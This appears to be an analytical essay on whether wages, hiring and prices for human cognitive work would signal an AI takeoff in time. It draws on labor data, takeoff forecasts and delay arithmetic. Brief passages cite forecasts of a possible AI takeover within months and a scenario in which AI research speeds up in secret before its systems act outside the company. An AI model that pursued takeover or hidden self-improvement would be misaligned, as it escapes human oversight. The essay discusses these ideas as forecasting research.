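White-collar employment is about 1.5 million jobs below the level its trend predicted. About 700,000 of that is an actual decline since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 are jobs that the trend predicted but employers never added. The researchers write that employers didn't lay these workers off but never hired them. In industries that use AI heavily, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. Across the wider economy, the share hardly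 changed.

The researchers name two other possible causes, higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom. Using a trend line also requires assuming that the growth of 2005 to 2019 would have continued for seven more years.

Output kept growing in the industries that lost jobs. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) covers finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services, which together make up over 40% of the US economy. They have been losing jobs since late 2022. For an employer, more output from fewer people has much the same effect as a price cut. If 95 people on unchanged salaries do 5% more work than 100 people used to, the labor cost of each piece of work is down by almost 10%, yet a salary survey would show no change. (These numbers are illustrative.)

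### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most closely watched evidence concerns early-career workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. It includes only firms present from January 2021 to June 2026, so that new ADP customers don't distort the numbers. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with.

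Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups.

Older workers show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. Young workers fell behind because employers hired fewer of them, even though they left or lost their jobs at a lower rate than before. Their employment fell most in occupations where people mainly have AI do tasks for them, and did not fall in the same way where people mainly use AI to help with their own work.

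Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused, and they list the reasons for doubt:

- **Earlier swings.** Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose 13 percentage points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of the fall only undid the pandemic boom. The other 17 took the exposed jobs below where they started.
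- **Education.** Exposed jobs tend to employ graduates. Adjusting for this cuts the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 points to 9. But the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn at college.
- **Other data.** From 2022 to 2024 a large government survey shows a gap of only 2.2 points, and the true figure could be zero. ADP's data for the same period show 13.2 points.

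The timing also casts some doubt on AI as the cause. According to SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, other researchers have found that hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs in the US and the UK began to fall in 2022, but ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of that year.

Young workers' employment in AI-exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that workplaces that encouraged chatbot use were not driving the decline. Something other than chatbot adoption may explain it, at least up to the end of 2024, although firms could also have stopped hiring because they expected to introduce AI later.

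In *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, published by Brookings, researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale report that the labor market as a whole was broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They measured changes in the mix of occupations, since the most exposed occupations should have lost share if AI were automating jobs on a large scale.

The Yale and Stanford findings are compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the Stanford sample, and a little over half of them were in the exposed groups, so an 11% drop in their jobs removes less than 0.7% of all jobs in the sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses, since employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%, compared with 6% overall.

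### What happened to pay

Young workers' pay has moved much less than their employment. Base salaries, adjusted for inflation, show little difference between jobs more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Young recruits' starting salaries show no clear relationship with exposure. The records leave out bonuses, commissions and company shares, which matter most in the well-paid jobs that AI affects most, so employers could have cut total pay without the cuts appearing in the data.

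In the 2025 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its late 2022 peak. Yet after ChatGPT's release, base pay grew somewhat faster for developers of that age than for older ones, though the difference had narrowed by mid-2026. Their pay may have grown faster because firms mainly stopped hiring lower-paid developers. If a firm that used to recruit five graduates at $80,000 and five at $120,000 now recruits only the higher-paid five, its average starting pay rises from $100,000 to $120,000 even though it hires half as many people.

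Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. In the occupations with the heaviest use, they report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable effect on the number of jobs. They estimate the wage loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

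If this is right, the price of some cognitive work has already fallen. But the effect is largest among low-paid workers, with a 24.3% decline for service workers and no statistically significant decline for top earners. AI is a doubtful explanation for that pattern. Employers competed hard for low-paid staff in 2021 and 2022 and pushed up their wages, so slower growth afterward could be a return to normal. The Stanford records follow individual employees from month to month, so they are a better guide to whether an employer has changed what it pays.

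New graduates' earnings have fallen even though starting salaries for a given job have not. A US Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and initial earnings by 13% among graduates whose college majors are most exposed to AI. Part of the fall in earnings comes from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying industries. For example, a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop instead of at a software firm earns much less, even if neither employer has changed its starting salary.

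### Whether anything changed after October 2025

Some of the data below end before Anthropic's speed-up began, and others cover only the first months of the faster period.

| Market | Latest price or pay | Latest jobs or volume | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance work | Earnings per contract down about 3% for writers and editors (2023) | Writing and coding jobs down 21% (2023) | Data end earlier |
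| Software and IT outsourcing | Young US developers' pay up slightly more than older developers' (June 2026); Philippine revenue per worker flat (2025) | Young US developers' jobs down nearly 20% (July 2025); Philippine jobs up to 1.9 million (2025) | No visible break |
| Translation | 43% of surveyed British translators report lower-value income (early 2024) | 28,000 US jobs never created (2010–2023) | Data end earlier |
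| Legal and accounting | US legal fees up 7.5% in a year (March 2026); Danish accountants' pay unaffected (December 2024) | Danish lawyers' and accountants' hours unaffected (December 2024) | Legal fees rose faster |
| Customer support | $2 to $10 per call answered by a person (rough estimate) | Headcount 5.3% below peak (2026) | Steepest fall so far |
| Salaried office work | Base pay much the same in more and less exposed jobs (June 2026) | 1.5 million jobs below trend (November 2026) | Decline continued, no clear break |

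Legal fees are the only price series here with monthly figures from before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9% in the seven months to October and 5.6% in the next five. Lawyers' annual rate increases in January account for most of the difference, and an AI that was replacing lawyers should have pushed fees down.

Call center headcount is the most likely place to see a response to faster AI, and its latest annual fall is the steepest on record. But the annual falls had been getting steeper since 2024, before progress at Anthropic sped up, and the latest one covers months both before and after October.

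Among young workers, the employment gap between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs was 15% in July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, so it had widened by roughly 0.47 percentage points a month. At that rate it would have reached 20% by June 2026. If it had widened twice as fast from October 2025 onward, in line with METR's estimate for Anthropic's models, it would have reached about 24%. It actually reached 19%, so it grew no faster than before, and perhaps slightly more slowly.

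Measured the same way, the gap grew from 15% in the 2025 version of the paper to 19% in the 2026 version, released less than a year later. The headline figures, 13% and 19%, make the increase look larger because the 2025 figure came from a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, while the 2026 figure is a simple comparison.

The calculation can't rule out a delayed effect. Employers may take a year or more to adjust hiring to a better model, and the payroll data cover only eight months after October 2025. Anthropic is also only one supplier, and METR's estimate of the speed-up falls to about 1.4 times when it includes other developers' models. At that pace the gap would have reached about 22%, too close to the steady path for two readings a year apart to distinguish them reliably.

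## Parts of the labor market that could move early

A few labor markets could react to a takeoff sooner than call centers and law firms, which are far removed from the companies where it would begin. AI developers compete for researchers, and they pay lawyers, bankers and programmers by the hour to produce training data. Other employers, students and buyers act on what they expect AI to do, sometimes before it can do it. These markets are the strongest reason to doubt that prices would stay flat during a takeoff, because a single price or hiring figure that moved early enough would reveal it.

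### Pay for AI researchers

AI should raise researchers' pay before it lowers it. A researcher who hands half of the work to AI has time to finish twice as many projects, and one who hands over 90% can finish ten times as many:

output per researcher = original output ÷ (1 − share of the work AI does).

Extra projects are worth less than the first ones. But even if the value of each project fell by three-quarters, a researcher who finished ten times as many would be worth 2.5 times as much to the company. Once AI does 100% of the work, the company no longer needs the researcher, who is then worth only the cost of the computing power that would do the same job. Pay could therefore be close to its peak shortly before it collapses. (These numbers are illustrative.)

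The rise in researchers' pay depends on having enough chips. If projects have to wait for computing power, a researcher with ten times as many ideas is not worth much more, and the company will spend its money on chips instead. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) finds something similar for the whole economy. Wages can fall well before AI does everything if automation spreads faster than the capital stock grows, because labor then becomes too plentiful relative to capital.

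So far AI companies have been bidding up researchers' pay. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's rivals were using very high pay and strict noncompetes, which bar people from joining a competitor, to keep their best researchers. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but Meta disputed this.

The companies can afford high pay. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in July 2026, or about $14 million for each of the roughly 4,700 people who worked there in June. Much of the pay comes as company shares, which surveys of base salaries miss. In the third quarter Anthropic had an operating margin of −3%, or 15% without share-based pay and non-cash charitable gifts. Those two items totaled about $3.1 billion, so share-based pay was at most about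 $650,000 per employee for the quarter.

High pay is still weak evidence of a takeoff. A rich company that falls behind can start a bidding war to catch up, even if AI is improving at its usual pace. Researchers also stay at companies for reasons other than money. Palazzolo, in *The Cult of Anthropic*, calls Anthropic's staff perhaps the most ideologically devoted at any AI developer, so their pay may understate what they are worth to the company.

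### Fewer juniors at a growing company

Anthropic is still hiring. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* reports 4,747 employees in June 2026, up from 617 in 2023, and 95% more job postings than in 2025. Palazzolo's profile of the company gives a lower figure, around 3,000 in May, but that is also about ten times the number at the end of 2023.

Anthropic has changed whom it hires. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the company's study of its own staff, which found that the junior share of technical hires had fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025. The junior share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Over the same period the company tripled in size. If its technical departments also tripled, it now employs about twice as many technical juniors as before. If technical hiring tripled too, the number of juniors it recruits is unchanged.

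The timing is more informative than the shares. Anthropic's job postings for juniors have fallen especially sharply since December 2025, two months after the start of the period in which METR found faster progress. Job postings are public, so an outsider tracking them might have noticed a change almost a year before METR published its estimate. But this is one company, and a firm growing this fast may want experienced people for other reasons.

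*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) connects the change to AI agents. By August, agents that staff used interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their week to read everything their agents produced. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and hiring managers put more weight on judgment and less on technical skill. The formula above would predict this if the last tasks left to people are choosing and checking the work.

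Anthropic sells these agents, and it published the study shortly before an expected stock market listing. Researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned its motives and framing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026).

A hiring freeze at a large developer can also mean very little. In March 2026, The Information reported that Microsoft had told managers in its cloud and North American sales groups to suspend hiring. Microsoft often slows hiring toward the end of its financial year, and these groups work more on selling AI than on developing it.

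### Experts who write training data

A lawyer who works for an AI company might write a contract problem, list what a good answer must contain and mark the model's attempts. Suppose this takes five hours at $200 an hour. If the company then uses the problem for 10,000 practice attempts, the lawyer's time costs ten cents per attempt. The company can afford to pay more than the lawyer's usual clients do, and it will want the lawyer most while its model is nearly good enough at law to be useful. The rate can therefore rise because the lawyer's own work is about to be automated, and fall once the model no longer learns anything from the lawyer. (These figures are illustrative.)

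Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to help train its models on financial work. Mercor, which recruits such experts and also runs tests, said around the same time that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average. People without special expertise did worse. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI laid off about 500 general data workers and said it would hire ten times as many specialists.

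These rates could change within days because the experts work by the hour and have no long contracts. They could also show which profession developers plan to automate next. If AI learned to write and mark its own practice problems, demand for these experts might collapse before AI took over any of their ordinary work.

However, the market has few buyers, and The Information reports that Mercor's growth relies on the biggest AI companies. If one of them changed supplier or cut its budget, rates could fall sharply for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. The market is also too small to raise pay for lawyers in general.

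### Acting before AI can do the work

Hiring a beginner is an investment, so it depends on what the employer expects. Suppose a junior analyst costs $100,000 a year and produces work worth $70,000 in the first year and $130,000 in each of the next two. The firm loses $30,000 and then earns back $60,000. If it thinks there is a chance *p* that AI will take over the job after the first year, the expected gain is

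−$30,000 + (1 − *p*) × $60,000.

This is negative whenever *p* is above 50%. The firm would then stop hiring juniors although no AI can yet do their job, and the salaries of its existing analysts would stay the same. (The numbers are illustrative.)

Someone who chooses a degree in 2026 cares about pay in 2030, so enrollment in computing could fall long before programmers' pay did. But students choose once a year, so enrollment would give at most one reading during a nine-month takeoff. If many students avoided computing and AI then fell short of expectations, the shortage of graduates would push their pay up.

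Buyers who expect cheaper AI can also put off signing long contracts and extend their old ones month by month. Some large outsourcing companies report the value of their new contracts every quarter, so outsiders could see a drop.

Some employers have already cut their hiring plans because of AI. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) describes interviews that Anthropic held with 58 of its US business customers. Few had laid off US staff because of AI, and contractors, especially offshore ones, were the first to lose work. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies said AI had reduced their hiring, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the hiring cuts came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. One planned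 to hire over 90% fewer document reviewers after it began using an AI agent for the checks.

Anthropic chose these customers for variety, so they aren't a representative sample of employers. They also already used AI for some of the work, so it is hard to say how much of the cut came from expectations. Still, their cases suggest that hiring plans change well before pay does.

Expectations about AI's effect on jobs are often wrong. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. A year later, 14% said it had. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than humans could, but hospitals still needed radiologists a decade later.

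Junior employment could also fall without a takeoff if employers stop hiring juniors because they expect one.

### A model in which wages move first

In October 2026, three Google DeepMind researchers published an essay in *The Economics of Intelligence* on when AI will transform the economy (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026). Announcing it, Imas wrote that AI's impact will likely show up in wages before it shows up in market structure or employment.

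*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) sets out the model behind the essay. The model separates competence, or skill at particular tasks, from coordination, or the ability to work well with others. Competence raises output per worker in a firm of any size. Coordination determines how large a firm can grow before the trouble of working together outweighs the gains from dividing up the work.

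One example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Each coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and each writer scores the reverse. The model combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. A coder alone has a competence of 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 on each skill, so its competence is 5. AI can therefore be more competent than the average person but less competent than a team.

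The best size for a firm in the example is

best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − average coordination) − 1.

At the specialists' coordination score of 0.75, the best size is six people. At 0.95 it is 34, and at 1 or above there is no limit. Current AI appears to score well below 1. Imas and colleagues cite estimates from Ord that doubling the number of AI copies raises output by only about 39% to 60%, though these estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner.

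Now suppose any firm can rent copies of an AI that matches the average person, at a cost of 1 per copy. A person in a well-balanced team produces 13 units of output, while an AI copy produces about 5. Everyone keeps their job, because each person does the work of about 2.6 copies, but pay falls. Firms that use only AI keep adding output until the price of output falls by about a third, to the cost of producing it with AI. Specialists' pay drops from 4.15 to 2.90, and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30. If AI then becomes better than every person at both tasks, but no better at coordination, specialists' pay falls to 0.39.

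Pay moves first in this example because it has a long way to fall. The example assumes that people can get 0.25 without working, so a job paying 0.39 is still worth keeping. When Imas and colleagues raise that fallback to 1, employment can fall before pay. In one run, AI's skill rises from 3 to 3.4 and a firm cuts its specialists from about 4.6 to none, while their pay stays at 1. In another, AI's coordination improves until firms run by AI alone undercut human ones, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once, along with whatever they earned above the fallback.

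Wages in the model also adjust immediately. If employers avoid cutting pay, they cut jobs first, as in the scenarios from Korinek and colleagues.

It is also uncertain whether pay would rise or fall. In the model, wages first rise and then fall when AI takes over tasks one by one and coordination plays no part. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) finds the opposite pattern in another model of people and machines working together, where total labor income falls while AI is weaker than people and rises after AI overtakes them. Someone who expects pay to move in one direction could therefore easily misread a move in the other.

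Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The order they describe also covers only economic effects, so wages could move before jobs but still long after a takeoff had begun.

### If the best AI stays inside the company

The fall in wages depends on firms being able to rent the AI. If a developer keeps its best model for itself, other firms can rent only weaker ones. In the example, specialists at other firms would still earn 2.90, the level set by the public AI, even if the developer had a private AI that would lower their pay to 0.39 if released. Their pay would therefore reflect only the AI that companies sell, not any stronger models they keep private.

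A developer could keep its AI private and sell the AI's work, such as software or legal documents, for less than anyone else charges. The price of that work would fall, and so would wages for people who do it. But outsiders would notice a new supplier taking over the market, so wages would no longer be the first thing to change. The developer would also have to take chips away from its own research to do this work.

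Pay for researchers at the leading AI developer could stay high too. Even if AI had replaced most of their work there, rivals might still need them badly and keep making them offers. The leading developer could then stop hiring juniors and let its research staff shrink without pay falling across the industry. Pay would not drop until rivals could also manage without researchers, unless noncompetes kept researchers from accepting the rivals' offers.

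## Whether prices lead, lag or say nothing about takeoff

Prices for human cognitive work can provide warning of a takeoff only if they change before it ends. Unreleased models, slow adoption and fixed contracts each delay that change by some months, so the takeoff would have to last longer than these delays. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so estimates of its length come from models and judgment.

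### How long a takeoff might last

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures takeoff from the point when AI can do all the coding at a leading company to the arrival of superintelligence. With inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of its developers, the model gave a 26% chance that this would take less than a year and a 43% chance that it would take less than three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out automated chip production and automation in the wider economy. The remaining 40% covers slower takeoffs and those that stall until companies get more computing power.

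In April 2025, the same group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence within about a year. Its *Takeoff Forecast* bases that pace partly on intuition because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that continued, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the figure to 75%, which would mean that a takeoff lasting one year in the scenario would take 16 months, rather than about 18 at 65%.

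METR's report on Anthropic then pushed Lifland and colleagues the other way, toward expecting faster progress. They now think METR's figures imply that AI is speeding up progress at least 1.7 times. In August 2026, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. They cite a simple model by Tom Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if a software-only takeoff is possible. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028, less than fourteen months after they wrote.

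Davidson had already modeled the length of a software-only takeoff with Tom Houlden in 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, that work relies mainly on trends in how efficiently AI reaches a given level of performance. The project itself puts more weight on research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them.

Two other estimates are close to a year and a half. Chan and colleagues estimate that progress would be ten times faster about that long after full automation, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, growth becomes infinite after about 17 months under illustrative values, though the same values give 11.5 to 19 months depending on what "doubling time" means. Both estimates use the same figures for the returns to research, so their agreement adds little evidence.

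Ord doesn't say how many months a takeoff would last, but the generation time, meaning how long each round of improvement takes, limits how fast it could be. Some rounds take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software that runs it, while developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines might take decades. If the rounds that matter most could not take less than three months, a one-year takeoff would include at most four of them.

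Opinion has moved toward shorter estimates, but some people doubt that a takeoff will happen at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, who argued for a slow takeoff in 2018, now predicts very rapid progress very soon and a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe a July 2025 workshop where participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off early.

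### Adding up the delays

Suppose that a company uses a new model for three months before selling it, buyers take nine months to reorganize their work around it, and wages and contract prices take another twelve months to adjust. Statisticians then need six weeks to collect and publish the figures. The total is 25.5 months. (These delays are illustrative, as are the variations below.)

A one-year takeoff would end more than a year before the price change was published. In a three-year takeoff, the change would be published with 10.5 months left. Lifland's odds of a takeoff shorter than one year and of one shorter than three years imply a 30% to 60% chance that takeoff would finish before the change was published. However, he measures takeoff from when AI can do all the coding, and AI progress might begin to speed itself up before then. If that began a year earlier, prices would have an extra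 year to react.

Repricing is the longest delay in the example, but even without it the total would be 13.5 months, longer than a one-year takeoff. If buyers renegotiated while they reorganized, so that adoption and repricing overlapped completely, the total would be 16.5 months. At least two delays would have to shrink a lot for a one-year takeoff to become visible before it ended.

Stronger AI would mainly shorten the time it takes to adopt AI. It can't make contracts come up for renewal sooner, and companies might wait longer to release it, since a model that is better at research is more valuable to a company that keeps it to itself.

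| Delay in months | Starting case | Stronger AI, faster adoption | Stronger AI, kept back longer | Freelance market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Adoption | 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Repricing | 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Publication | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **25.5** | **18.5** | **24.5** | **6.5** |

In the third case, adoption takes seven months less, but secrecy lasts six months longer, which cancels most of the gain. Only the freelance market reacts within a one-year takeoff, 5.5 months before it ends.

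Even that overstates how clear the warning would be, because the totals treat a takeoff as a sudden change. At onset, AI is where steady progress would have taken it, and the gap opens slowly. Suppose the pace of progress rises by the same percentage every month until it is ten times faster at the end of a three-year takeoff. At that point, prices with a 25.5-month delay would reflect the AI of month 10.5, which is about four and a half months ahead of where steady progress would have put it, so an observer would have to notice that fees had fallen that much earlier than expected.

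The freelance market gives no better a signal in a one-year takeoff with the same tenfold rise. At the end of that year, fees would reflect the AI of month 5.5, which was about four months ahead of the old path, while the AI inside the company would be nearly three years ahead.

### Late signs and uninformative ones

If prices for cognitive work lag a takeoff, waiting will make them useful evidence. Waiting won't help if prices are uninformative, meaning they would fall about as often without a takeoff as with one.

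Suppose that within some period prices for cognitive work fall noticeably in 15% of worlds with no takeoff, because ordinary AI progress gets cheap enough. In worlds with a software-only takeoff, suppose they fall in 10%. That figure is lower because the leading company keeps its best models and uses chips for research that would otherwise serve customers. Prices therefore stay flat in 90% of software-only takeoffs and 85% of worlds without a takeoff. Seeing flat prices multiplies the odds of a software-only takeoff by

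90% ÷ 85% ≈ 1.06.

An observer who thought the chance of such a takeoff was 20% should now think it is 21%. A fall in prices multiplies the odds by 10 ÷ 15, or about 0.67, which lowers 20% to 14%. Neither result should change anyone's plans. (All the probabilities in this calculation are illustrative.)

A takeoff driven by broad automation is different because it requires AI to do a great deal of paid work. If prices fall in 70% of those worlds, a fall multiplies the odds by 70 ÷ 15, or about 4.7, and flat prices multiply them by 30 ÷ 85, or about 0.35. Starting again from 20%, a fall raises the chance to 54% and flat prices cut it to 8%.

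An observer rarely knows in advance which kind of takeoff to look for. If the starting chances are 80% for no takeoff and 10% for each kind, the same assumptions give:

| | Before looking | After prices fall | After prices stay flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No takeoff | 80% | 60% | 85% |
| Software-only takeoff | 10% | 5% | 11% |
| Broadly deployed takeoff | 10% | 35% | 4% |

Flat prices lower the estimated chance of a takeoff from 20% to 15%, and all of that reduction comes from the broadly deployed kind. A year of flat wages therefore barely changes the estimated chance of a software-only takeoff.

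The 70% also depends on how long the takeoff has been running. Six months after onset, the delays may still be keeping even a broadly deployed takeoff out of the price figures. The chance of a fall would then be about 15%, the same as without a takeoff, and prices would become informative only as the delays ran out. In a software-only takeoff, the ratio could stay close to 1 until the company started selling what it had built.

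The weakest assumption is that prices would fall in 10% of software-only takeoffs. The figure might be 30% if freelance fees or the hourly rates of people who write training data reacted in time. A fall in prices would then double the odds of such a takeoff. Flat prices would multiply the odds by 0.82, so they would still be poor evidence that no takeoff was happening.

### When prices fall and there is no takeoff

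In the example with three possibilities, prices fall without a takeoff in 12% of all worlds and with a takeoff in 8%, so most price falls are false alarms. Prices are much more likely to fall in a broadly deployed takeoff than without one, but worlds without a takeoff are more common.

Demand and pay for human cognitive work can fall without a fast takeoff. Postings for freelance writing fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while AI was improving at its ordinary pace. A recession or the end of a hiring boom can also cut fees.

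Watching more markets makes an early reaction easier to catch and a false alarm more likely. Suppose an analyst follows 20 kinds of cognitive service, and each has a 5% chance of an unusual fall in any year without a takeoff. If the falls are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

This weakens the argument that a single fast-moving price would reveal a takeoff. That price might move early enough, but some price falls sharply in most ordinary years, so an analyst would need to know beforehand which one to trust. An analyst can reduce the problem by choosing a few markets in advance, such as freelance programming, and requiring their prices to fall faster than before and at about the same time. However, those conditions take longer to meet.

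The harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond to it. Extra help for translators who have lost their income is worth paying for whatever caused the loss, but a government that halted AI research because translation fees had dropped would be making a serious mistake if the drop did not signal a takeoff.

### Fast, slow and broadly deployed takeoffs

In a fast software-only takeoff, where AI goes from the onset of takeoff to far beyond human ability in about a year, most prices for human cognitive work would be uninformative until afterward, when they would move if people still set prices in the same way. Freelance fees might move a few months before the end, but the change would be hard to distinguish from the effect of ordinary AI progress. Toner and colleagues describe the extreme version, in which AI research speeds up in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems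 start operating outside the company and suddenly have a very large impact.

In a slow software-only takeoff lasting three years, prices would be a lagging sign. New contracts and freelance work could show the change in the second year, and average wages might not show it until the third. A government could still act, but only on evidence that would look weak at first. If the company stopped releasing its models, a three-year takeoff could be as invisible as a one-year one.

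If a takeoff depends on broad deployment, because it needs revenue or practice in real workplaces, the delays that hold prices back also slow the takeoff. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, any fixed delay before improvements feed back into research prevents growth from reaching infinity in finite time, though growth can still be faster than exponential. If each round of improvement needed three months for release and nine for adoption, four rounds would take four years. Prices for the most exposed services would have time to fall before the takeoff began, which would make them a leading sign, and most other prices would fall well before it ended.

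A takeoff could also change from one kind to another. A company might spend a year improving its models in private and then sell them widely to pay for more chips. Prices would stay flat that year and then fall abruptly, after the most important decisions about the technology had been made.

### Other signs

AI companies' revenue lags less than wages do, because a customer who starts paying for a coding agent adds to revenue that month, long before anyone renegotiates a programmer's salary. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cited Claude Code's annualized revenue, which had passed $2.5 billion nine months after release, along with faster progress on coding tests. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

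The AI Futures Project has also tried extending the revenue trend. In late 2025 it estimated that the leading AI companies were earning roughly $20 billion a year and that this revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The project gives this method some weight but notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually leveled off. It is also unclear what level of revenue would mean that AI had matched general human ability.

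AI companies' revenue did react in 2026, when most prices for human work did not. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of the year, faster than the earlier trend. But like prices, revenue can't reflect a model that isn't for sale, and it also grows quickly when AI progress is steady. A company that moved its chips from customers to research might even report slower growth during a takeoff.

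The best candidates for leading signs are inside the AI companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and of the effects. One is the capital share of research spending, the part spent on capital such as computing power instead of on people. It could rise as soon as a company chose to buy more chips instead of hiring another researcher, without waiting for a product release or a contract renewal. Other measures track how researchers spend their time and how the company divides its computing power. Outsiders could estimate headcount and the division of computing power from public sources, but most of the other measures need the companies' cooperation.

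Not all measures from inside AI companies come early. Toner and colleagues expect test scores to lead, since an AI has to be able to do a task before anyone can rely on it. Companies' use of AI may trail. They warn that hiring could be especially slow to react if AI sidelined researchers before the company changed whom it hired or fired. This is a reason for caution about the falling share of juniors at Anthropic, which might keep falling at the same rate through a takeoff. Companies also have an incentive to publish the figures that attract investors.

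The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says its Transformation Tracker follows direct measures of economic impact "rather than more leading, speculative indicators." The tracker also compares one-year averages, so it would show only about half of a jump that happened six months ago. Real interest rates are a partial exception to this lag, because savers demand higher interest today if they expect to be much richer soon. The tracker could help confirm a broadly deployed takeoff, but a fast software-only takeoff could finish before any of the tracker's output or productivity series moved.

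Even an observer with perfect inside information would need time to recognize a takeoff. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* considers one who sees every improvement immediately and knows both the starting rate and exactly how fast it would speed up in a takeoff. If each improvement makes the software 10% better, the paper's formula implies that the observer would need about 29 improvements to tell acceleration from steady progress with a 5% chance of error. Under the paper's illustrative values, those would take about 11 of the 17 months before growth became infinite. With improvements of 1% each, the observer would need about 130, but they would arrive faster and take less than seven months in total.

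Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about how growth will continue. Toner and colleagues found the same problem among the workshop's experts. When a model struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, one side could see a limit to its general intelligence, while the other could see a software fault that better tools would soon fix.
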